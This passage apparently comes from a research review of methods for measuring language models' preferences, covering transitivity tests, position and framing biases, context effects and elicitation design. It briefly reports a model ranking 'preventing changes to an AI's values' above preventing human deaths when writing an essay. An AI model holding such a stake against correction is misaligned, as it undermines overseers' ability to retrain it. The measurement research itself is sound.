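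The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases. They remained larger when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so the excess did not come from pooling different prompts. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the driving dilemmas. The smallest excesses deserve little weight, because the curve relies on an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together.

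Chawla and colleagues conclude from this that no single ordering can explain the choices, and they name Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* among the models that fail. This goes too far, because it relies on their claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true only if the noise is the same for every option. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

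Suppose three outcomes have the following utilities, with independent normal noise.

| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.5 | 3 |

A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 56% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, but under the model it does so only 69% of the time, because C's utility varies so much that C often wins even against an option with a much higher mean. The utility of an outcome such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property" might vary like this if its appeal depends on consequences that the text leaves open. The ordering by mean utility is still A, B, C, and it predicts the majority choice in every pair.

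A majority cycle that is not a sampling accident refutes the Thurstone model even with separate variances, whereas a failure of strong stochastic transitivity refutes only the version with equal variances. In the model, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, whatever the variances are. If A beats B and B beats C by majority, A must therefore have a higher mean than C and beat it too.

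An intermediate condition requires A to beat C at a rate no lower than the smaller of the A–B and B–C rates. This follows because √[σ²(A) + σ²(C)] can never exceed the sum of the corresponding terms for A–B and B–C. The example meets this condition, since 69% is above 56%. Chawla and colleagues could run the same simulations with this weaker requirement, and a significant excess would count against the 2025 fit as well.

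In the one majority cycle reported, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. This is evidence against any single ordering of these three people. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so one cycle cannot show how common majority cycles are.

### Several orderings in one model

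Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model contains several orderings, as an electorate does, and that each answer comes from one of them. In their model, an answer comes from ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. The choice rate is

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(uₖ(A) − uₖ(B))))].

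Each fit could use up to five orderings. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if all five have equal weight. On the driving dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For data from human participants, it was 2.57. The main human ordering, with 59% of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured protecting doctors and executives.

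Some orderings look like factual mistakes rather than rival values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third by population in two of its orderings, which had weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st out of 50 in the ordering with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent mistakes about particular items "structured confusion".

They also show that strong stochastic transitivity can fail badly when the mixture model finds only one ordering. The middle column of this table gives the typical excess shortfall with wording and order held constant.

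| Model and task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, driving dilemmas | 7.8 points | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 points | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 points | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, driving dilemmas | 3.3 points | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, half-lives | 1.9 points | 1.99 |

In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number was 1.00. A mixture cannot explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity in those cases, because a single Bradley–Terry ordering with coin tosses satisfies that condition. Unequal variances could explain them. If a model has learned some half-lives well and others hardly at all, the noise in its choices will differ from isotope to isotope.

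Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra orderings were overfitting by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and it improved predictions most on half-lives and driving dilemmas. The gains were small or absent on cities and jokes, although the fitted mixtures had as many as 4.86 orderings for cities and 3.49 for jokes. Better prediction is also weaker evidence for several orderings than it appears, because the comparison models gave every item the same noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a mixture from noise correlated between items.

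### Moral choices, one layout at a time

All three studies so far fitted their models to pooled answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested each presentation order separately. They showed five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. The seven scenes in a set violated different moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity, but came from the same band of severity, so the comparisons were close by design. Six bands and two presentation orders gave 12 sets per model, or 60 in total. They turned off the models' reasoning and took choice rates from the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers as its first token (the first unit of text it would produce), so they did not need repeated sampling.

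| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One order, with ties allowed, fits the majority choice in every pair | 36 |
| At least 90% of choices in every pair follow one order | 8 |
| A mixture of orders reproduces the choice rates | 13 |

The 24 sets that failed the first condition contain majority cycles, which no Thurstone model with independent noise can reproduce, whatever its variances. But the 36 sets that passed are far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs in a set, only about one set in 400 would have no cycles.

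A model can also produce an order without weighing morals. Suppose that in each pair in a set, the scene higher on a fixed list is shown first, and the model always picks the first scene. Its choices then reproduce the list exactly and meet all three conditions. Swapping the scenes within each pair reverses the ranking. Grok came close to this in one band of severity, where physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad and emotional harm rose from second least bad to worst.

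Across the models, reversing the presentation changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six bands. Any change counted, from two neighbours swapping places to a complete reversal, and the top of the rankings was steadier than the middle. Physical harm was the worst or second-worst violation in 28 of the 36 sets with an order.

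Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice rates over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now fitted both a single order and a mixture, and their orders were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had also put these two at the ends. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order did not match any of the 12 sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its individual sets did.

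Opposite cycles can cancel in an average, as they can when researchers pool different people's answers.

| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B over C | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| C over A | 70% | 10% | 40% |

Both sets of rates violate the triangle inequality and contain a majority cycle, but the cycles run in opposite directions. The average of the two sets ranks A first, B second and C third, and satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity. Averaging tends to move rates closer to 50%, and rates near 50% easily satisfy the triangle inequality.

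Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artifact, and it is one in the sense that it does not describe how a model answers any particular set of questions. But four models from different developers would be unlikely to arrive at nearly the same order by chance. A better explanation is that they share a weak but real tendency, which position effects hide in each set and which appears when those effects cancel. The fifth model, Llama 4, had no such order even after averaging. Its averaged choices contained 11 cyclic triples. The maximum for seven options is 14, and random choices would produce about nine.

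*Utility Engineering* also averages over presentation orders, but its averages hide less position bias. If GPT-4o had answered "A" to a pair regardless of content, the pooled rate for that pair would be 50%. Since the more popular outcome was chosen 90.3% of the time on average, GPT-4o can have done this in at most about 19% of the pairs behind that average. The most likely reason for the difference is again spacing, because a lean towards one position matters much more when two scenes are equally severe than when one outcome is a kayak and the other an asteroid.

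### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings predict choices better, while Wasson and colleagues found that such mixtures rarely fit. The coin tosses that allow for error in Chawla and colleagues' model cannot explain this difference. A coin toss on every pair gives the same choice rates as an equal mixture of all possible rankings, and a Bradley–Terry model is also equivalent to a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues' model therefore cannot produce choice rates that would fail Wasson and colleagues' test. But errors that differ from pair to pair can break the triangle inequality on their own, as with people.

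More importantly, the two studies tested mixtures differently. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicted better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering, which even a wrong mixture can do. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture could reproduce the rates. When the probabilities are taken directly from the model, a set can fail that second test by a margin too small for repeated sampling to detect. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 95%. The triangle sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 = 2.03, just above the limit of 2, although the model follows one ranking almost perfectly. A similar failure must have occurred at least once with GPT-5.2, because six of its sets followed one order at least 90% of the time but only five fitted a mixture.

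The studies also pooled answers differently. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers combined from four wordings and two presentation orders. If each wording leads a model to a different ranking, the fitted mixture will contain several orderings even if the model keeps to one ranking under each wording. Wasson and colleagues' results show the same effect of pooling, since mixtures fitted only 13 of the 60 sets before averaging but four of the five models after it. Chawla and colleagues held wording and presentation order constant when they tested strong stochastic transitivity, but that does not show that the separate orderings would remain if the mixtures were fitted the same way.

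Reasoning could also matter, because some models in the mixture study wrote out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning could favour a different ordering in each sample. This cannot happen when the probability is taken from the first token with reasoning turned off. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers without it and still had an effective number of 4.48 on half-lives. Chawla and colleagues could measure how much of the mixture comes from their prompts by fitting it separately to each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

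## Framing and elicitation protocols for language models

A prompt that asks a language model to choose between two options must present one first, word both in a particular way, and place the question in some context. Each of these choices can change the model's answer, and with it the fitted utilities. The effects vary widely in size, and some of the most striking results come from comparing descriptions that are less equivalent than they look.

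### Position

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the stronger of two job candidates or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality and had the models compare only options in the same tier. For the colours, they chose pairs in which neither colour always won and asked about each pair 50 times in each order.

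They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in each of the 12 combinations of model and colour tier. It picked the first option among good colours and the second among poor ones. The résumés showed a similar pattern, and position mattered far more than gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 93.6% of the time when the candidates had the same gender and 92.8% when they did not.

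The 98% result shows that position alone can decide a close comparison. We cannot infer from it how often position decides ordinary comparisons, because the colour pairs were close by design and all three models are small and now old.

At temperature 1, where answers vary from one call to the next, eight of the 12 colour pairs showed a significant preference when answers from both orders were combined, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile, because position overrides it at temperature 0. They illustrate this with an option X worth 5.0, an option Y worth 5.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. To represent temperature 1, they add random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction. The table compares a chooser that follows these rules with one that tosses a coin.

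| Chooser | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Pooled rate for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers Y, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers Y, temperature 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

When answers are pooled across both orders, a model that always answers "A" gets the same rate as one that is split 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* treats such answers as indifference. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" on nearly all of its uncertain pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B" on nearly all of its own. That consistency fits indifference and a fixed bias equally well. The colour results fit neither account in its simplest form, because the favoured position changed with quality.

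The two sides disagree less than it seems. In the most lopsided résumé pair that Yin and colleagues highlight, the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, or 60% of the time, which is fairly close to indifference. They propose sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, and Mazeika and colleagues did roughly that, at temperature 1. The disagreement matters most when a model still answers "A" every time at that temperature, as GPT-4o did when choosing between $3,000 and a car.

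Varying the $3,000 in small steps could settle such a case. A model with precise preferences can be indifferent at only one amount, so if "always A" persists from, say, $2,000 to $5,000, either the model's preferences are coarse or its position bias is strong enough to outweigh large differences in cash. The model's answer probabilities could distinguish these explanations. The log odds of choosing the cash, averaged over the two orders, should rise steadily with the amount if the cause is position bias, and stay flat if the model is indifferent over the whole range.

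Pooling the two orders also distorts the scores when the position effects do not cancel exactly. Suppose preference adds d to the log odds of choosing X, and position adds b to the log odds of whichever option comes first. The log odds of X are then d + b when X is first and d − b when it is second. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the model picks X 92% of the time in one order and 18% in the other, so the pooled rate is 55%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled rate gives a score gap of 0.21, less than half the true 0.5. If b also varies with quality, as it seemed to in the colour experiment, pooling compresses some parts of the scale more than others.

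The researcher can avoid this by estimating b alongside the scores, which requires keeping the results from the two orders separate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly controls for position, after finding that all but one of its open-weight models favoured the first option.

### Wording

A change of wording produces a framing effect only if both versions describe the same options, so researchers need to check the descriptions before the results. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of an imaginary vote. In the first, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, anyone who chooses B dies if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

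The two versions have nearly the same rules. The second does not cover an exact tie, in which everyone survives under the first. It also never states that people who choose A survive when A wins, although a reader would probably infer this. The first leaves readers to infer that everyone survives if at least half choose B. It also states that every living human must vote, while the second does not specify who votes.

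Each model answered each version 20 times, and the share of B answers rose from 4.3% to 68.8%, counting refusals and other unusable replies in the total. Among valid answers, it rose from 4.5% to 76.5%, which multiplies the odds of choosing B by about 69. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between the two options moved by 4.2, three times the gap that corresponds to an 80% choice rate. The Mistral models went from no B answers to only B answers, while the DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, so the 20 repeats add little information and the evidence is closer to 82 observations than to 1,640, but the effect is still far too large to be noise.

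The wording may not have changed anyone's utility, because the outcome of the vote depends on what other people do. Choosing A is safe in both versions. Someone who wants everyone to live has a reason to choose B if she expects many others to do so, and the second version makes B look like the obvious way to save everyone. If she assumes the others are reading the same text, she can reasonably expect more B votes under the second version and change her own vote without changing her preferences over outcomes. The experiment would be cleaner if both versions stated how many other people had chosen B.

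Gain and loss wording avoids this complication, because nobody else's choice matters. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios with 600 units at risk, such as people in a disease outbreak. A safe option keeps a third of the units, and a risky one keeps either all of them or none. With the safe option, 200 people are saved for certain in the gain wording, and 400 die for certain in the loss wording. They wrote each scenario both ways and randomised whether the safe option was A or B, so neither the topic nor the option's position can explain the difference in choices.

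In some runs, the model could open at most two, three or four information cards about the options before choosing. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how the gap between the wordings changed with cards.

| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 11 | 4 |
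| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, four of the six models preferred the safe option under one wording and the gamble under the other. No function of the outcomes and their probabilities can reproduce those majorities, for the same reason that none could fit the marble lotteries. Here too, the two wordings are not quite equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Writing "200 are saved and 400 die" in both versions, and changing only the order of the two clauses, would show how much this ambiguity matters.

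The smaller gaps with cards are weak evidence that information makes a model less susceptible to framing. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which could make models choose the safe option more often under either wording. The rate of safe choices was already near 100% under the gain wording and had little room to rise, so this alone could narrow the gap. The prompt's format also changed between no cards and two. From two cards to four, the format stayed the same and the gap grew for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

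Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students, who could choose how many cards to open. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. This gap is smaller than any of the six models showed without cards, but the comparison is only rough because the students saw each topic under only one wording and always answered the gain scenarios first. Topic and order could account for some or all of the students' gap.

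The six models also answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording but reasoning models were not. If that result is reliable, a utility fitted to a model's answers without reasoning may differ from one fitted to its answers after reasoning.

### Context

Mazeika and colleagues placed long software-engineering logs before the question and found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed. But the logs were unrelated to the choices, so there was no reason to expect them to affect the answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead made the choice part of a task. The model chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in a fifth condition it got only the question. It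 could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, and collected over 1.2 million choices. About half compared countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. The rest compared pairs from a set of 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, covering human lives, money, animals, world events, and the powers and survival of AI systems. For these outcomes, they asked about all 1,225 pairs in both orders and fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context.

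The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts over the 50 outcomes. Still, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Within the category of human lives, Qwen3's rankings in its two least similar contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, compared with none under the bare question.

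Trhlik and colleagues then measured exchange rates between outcomes. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, divided one outcome's utility by another's, and compared the largest ratio across the five contexts with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The medians for individual models ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

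The 2.47 figure is harder to interpret than the changes in rank. The largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even when context has no effect, so the fair comparison is with five repetitions of the same context. The ratios also depend on the utility of "no change", their shared reference point. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, their ratio is 2. If "no change" alone becomes more attractive by 0.5, the utilities become 1.5 and 0.5 and the ratio rises to 3, although the difference between them is unchanged. Utilities close to zero can produce very large ratios, which may be why 5% of Mistral's pairs shifted by a factor of more than 155.

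The country comparisons give better evidence that context does more than add noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context altered the results significantly in 22 of 60 tests, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. All five models also ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than they did on average.

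A change of context may not be a pure framing effect, however. Someone who picks one argument for a school essay and another for a Reddit post may only be thinking of the audience. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction matters little to a developer who wants to predict what the model will write, but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model has one set of values. Asking the bare question cannot settle this, because the bare question is also a context, and on the 50 outcomes it was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after Reddit.

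### Judgments in dollars

Some systems ask a language model for numbers, such as the most a described customer would pay for a flight, instead of asking it to choose between options. In principle, these amounts give a cardinal scale without any assumption about noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such amounts agree with one another. They asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, eliciting both the most the customer would pay for one item and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between it and another.

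Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $350, and the model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for X and $500 for Y. She would gain $100 from X and $150 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $50 before she was indifferent between them. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise, its answers disagree by $30. The best-fitting utilities are $410 for X and $490 for Y, which miss each of the three answers by $10.

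Another check adds a third flight, Z. Suppose the model answers that raising Z's price by $10 would make it only as good as X, and that raising Y's price by $25 would make it only as good as Z. Raising Y's price by $35 should then make it only as good as X, but the model's direct answer was $20. The answers contain no cycle, since they all rank Y best and X worst, so a test for transitivity alone would miss the inconsistency.

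Ford and colleagues found large and persistent disagreements across the six models, especially between the two kinds of question. Because they compared average answers over repeated calls, random variation cannot be the cause. The result resembles preference reversals in people, whose prices and choices also disagree. The test assumes that each extra dollar in price lowers the customer's utility by exactly a dollar, which is less plausible for an apartment that strains her budget than for a cheap flight. It also measures only whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, so a model could pass with numbers that are wrong about the customer.

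### Measured utility and the quality of work

Fitting a utility function well to a model's choices does not show that the function guides anything beyond answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does in seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas. Three concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

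The models then completed writing tasks framed as competitions. If the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome. For each task, the model wrote one version to win an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another to win an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two versions without seeing the incentive.

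| Difference between the two prompts | Version expected to be better won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| No stated outcome, or a harmful one | 59.5% |

The confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small. The other rows rule out some easy explanations. The models could write better when told to, the judges could tell the difference, and the harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

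However, developers had probably trained the models to refuse the causes used as harmful outcomes, so the results may reflect that training rather than any weighing of consequences. The incentives may also have been too similar. Saving lives in a low-ranked country is still a good outcome, and a model could have reason to try as hard for it as for saving lives in a high-ranked one. Pairing a good outcome with one that the model ranks below "no change" would be a harder test.

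Quality of work is also only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' measured preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Perhaps a fitted utility predicts a model's other judgments about the same outcomes but not how hard it works to bring them about.

### A test for event-splitting

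None of the experiments above changed how a gamble's branches were listed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, but people also respect it when it is easy to see, as all 88 participants did with the unmerged marble lotteries. A search found no direct tests of event-splitting in language models.

The human results are a poor guide to what such a test would show. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory captured the choices of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The human results also depend on the details of the gamble. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) points out that when Bernheim and Sprenger listed a 60% chance of $20 as two 30% chances of $20, the cash value people placed on the gamble stayed essentially the same,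 but it fell when the two prizes differed slightly.

A direct test could use two boxes of 100 marbles, with numbers that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

| Form | Better box | Worse box |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 84 pay $130; 7 pay $26; 9 pay $20 | 77 pay $130; 7 pay $121; 16 pay $20 |
| Split | 77 pay $130; 7 pay $130; 7 pay $26; 9 pay $20 | 77 pay $130; 7 pay $121; 7 pay $20; 9 pay $20 |

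Each box pays the same prizes with the same chances in its merged and split forms, and the better box dominates the worse one. The two boxes have equal numbers of branches within each form, so a general dislike of long descriptions cannot favour either. Under Birnbaum's TAX model, with the parameters he used for people, the better box has a value of 61.4 and the worse one 82.1 when merged, but 70.5 and 67.3 when split. A language model that weighted branches as TAX does would therefore choose the worse box in the merged form and the better box in the split form.

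The researcher would ask about each form in both orders, giving four prompts. The next table uses invented results to show how to distinguish event-splitting from a position effect. Each entry gives the rate of choosing the worse box when the better box comes first, followed by the rate when the worse box comes first.

| Explanation | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Respects dominance | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
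| Event-splitting alone | 85%, 85% | 5%, 5% |
| Always picks the first box | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Event-splitting and a lean towards the first box | 60%, 100% | 0%, 40% |

Asking a model about one pair of boxes 100 times shows only how it answers that question. A better design would generate perhaps 40 pairs by the same method, vary the colours and the order of the branches, and treat the pair as the unit of analysis. It would also run each pair with and without reasoning, since a model that works out expected values will find the better box in either form.

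Passing this test would not rule out event-splitting effects, because a model might pass just by noticing that one box dominates the other. A follow-up could compare the worse box with a sure sum. The researcher would find the sum at which the model chooses the merged version of the box about half the time, then replace that version with the split one. Neither option dominates in this comparison, because the box may pay more or less than the sum. If splitting changes how often the model chooses the box, it would also change any utility fitted to those choices. Another version could make the split prizes differ by a few cents, to separate the effect of an extra branch from that of an extra prize, as Bernheim and Sprenger did with people.

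### What each precaution can catch

Asking each question in both orders keeps order bias from changing which option appears preferred, and analysing the answers from each order separately also keeps it from distorting the strength of the preference. Random labels address a different bias, towards a particular letter. If the first option is always called A, a model that always answers "A" may favour either the letter or the position. Varying label and position independently gives four versions of each question and separates the two biases. The researcher still has to record which version produced each answer, because an unrecorded bias looks like noise and pulls the rates towards 50%.

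Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, also let the model answer that two options are equally good, and recorded these ties separately from invalid replies. In their example, someone who needs protection from rain may be indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat but prefer either to a jacket. Allowing ties makes it easier to tell indifference from a position effect. Invalid replies need their own category because a refusal is closer to incomparability than to indifference. The Claude models in the voting experiment gave no usable answer to the second version in 80 of 280 trials, and counting those trials as ties would wrongly record them as judgments of indifference.

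Repeated sampling is less informative for language models than for people. The true-and-error model assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a session, but separate calls to a language model don't share state. Once the prompt is fixed, the answers are independent draws, so a repeated cycle adds no information beyond the choice rates. If a model does switch between several orderings, a researcher could observe it following a single one only by asking all three questions in the same conversation. The earlier answers would then be in the model's context, which might make the later ones more consistent with them.

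Finding cycles requires all three comparisons in a triple, preferably among close options. If Mazeika and colleagues had drawn their 8,965 pairs at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triples would have been complete. A design with fewer calls would fit rough scores first, then compare every pair among 20 neighbouring outcomes. This gives 190 pairs and 1,140 complete triples, and collecting 20 answers per pair in each order would take 7,600 calls. The researcher should use new answers for this stage, because triples picked for looking cyclic will include many that looked that way by chance.

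Transitivity is worth testing before fitting a utility model, because easy pairs can inflate the fitted model's held-out accuracy. Each order and wording should be tested separately, since averaging across them can hide opposite cycles. A language model that consistently prefers a dominated gamble can still pass the test, so a design should include some pairs with a known better option, like the marble boxes.

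No context is neutral enough to serve as the standard. The researcher can instead fit utilities in several contexts and report the range, alongside the range from repeating one context several times.

If cycles remain, Karnysheva and colleagues suggest treating the options in a cycle as tied. They draw an arrow from each option to every option it is at least as good as, then group any options that can reach each other by following arrows. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the result is a three-way tie above D. This makes the ranking transitive without imposing an order within the cycle.

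However, a single inconsistent pair can make the grouping lose the whole ranking. Suppose a model ranks ten options perfectly, except that its answer depends on position when it compares the best with the worst. The method counts that pair as a tie, so arrows run both ways between them, every option can reach every other, and all ten end up tied. Karnysheva and colleagues' other method gives each option a point for every win and half a point for every tie. The best option then scores 8.5, the next 8, and so on down to 0.5, which preserves the ranking. Grouping is safer if the researcher draws an arrow only where the choice rate is clearly above 50% in both orders and reports how many options each group contains.
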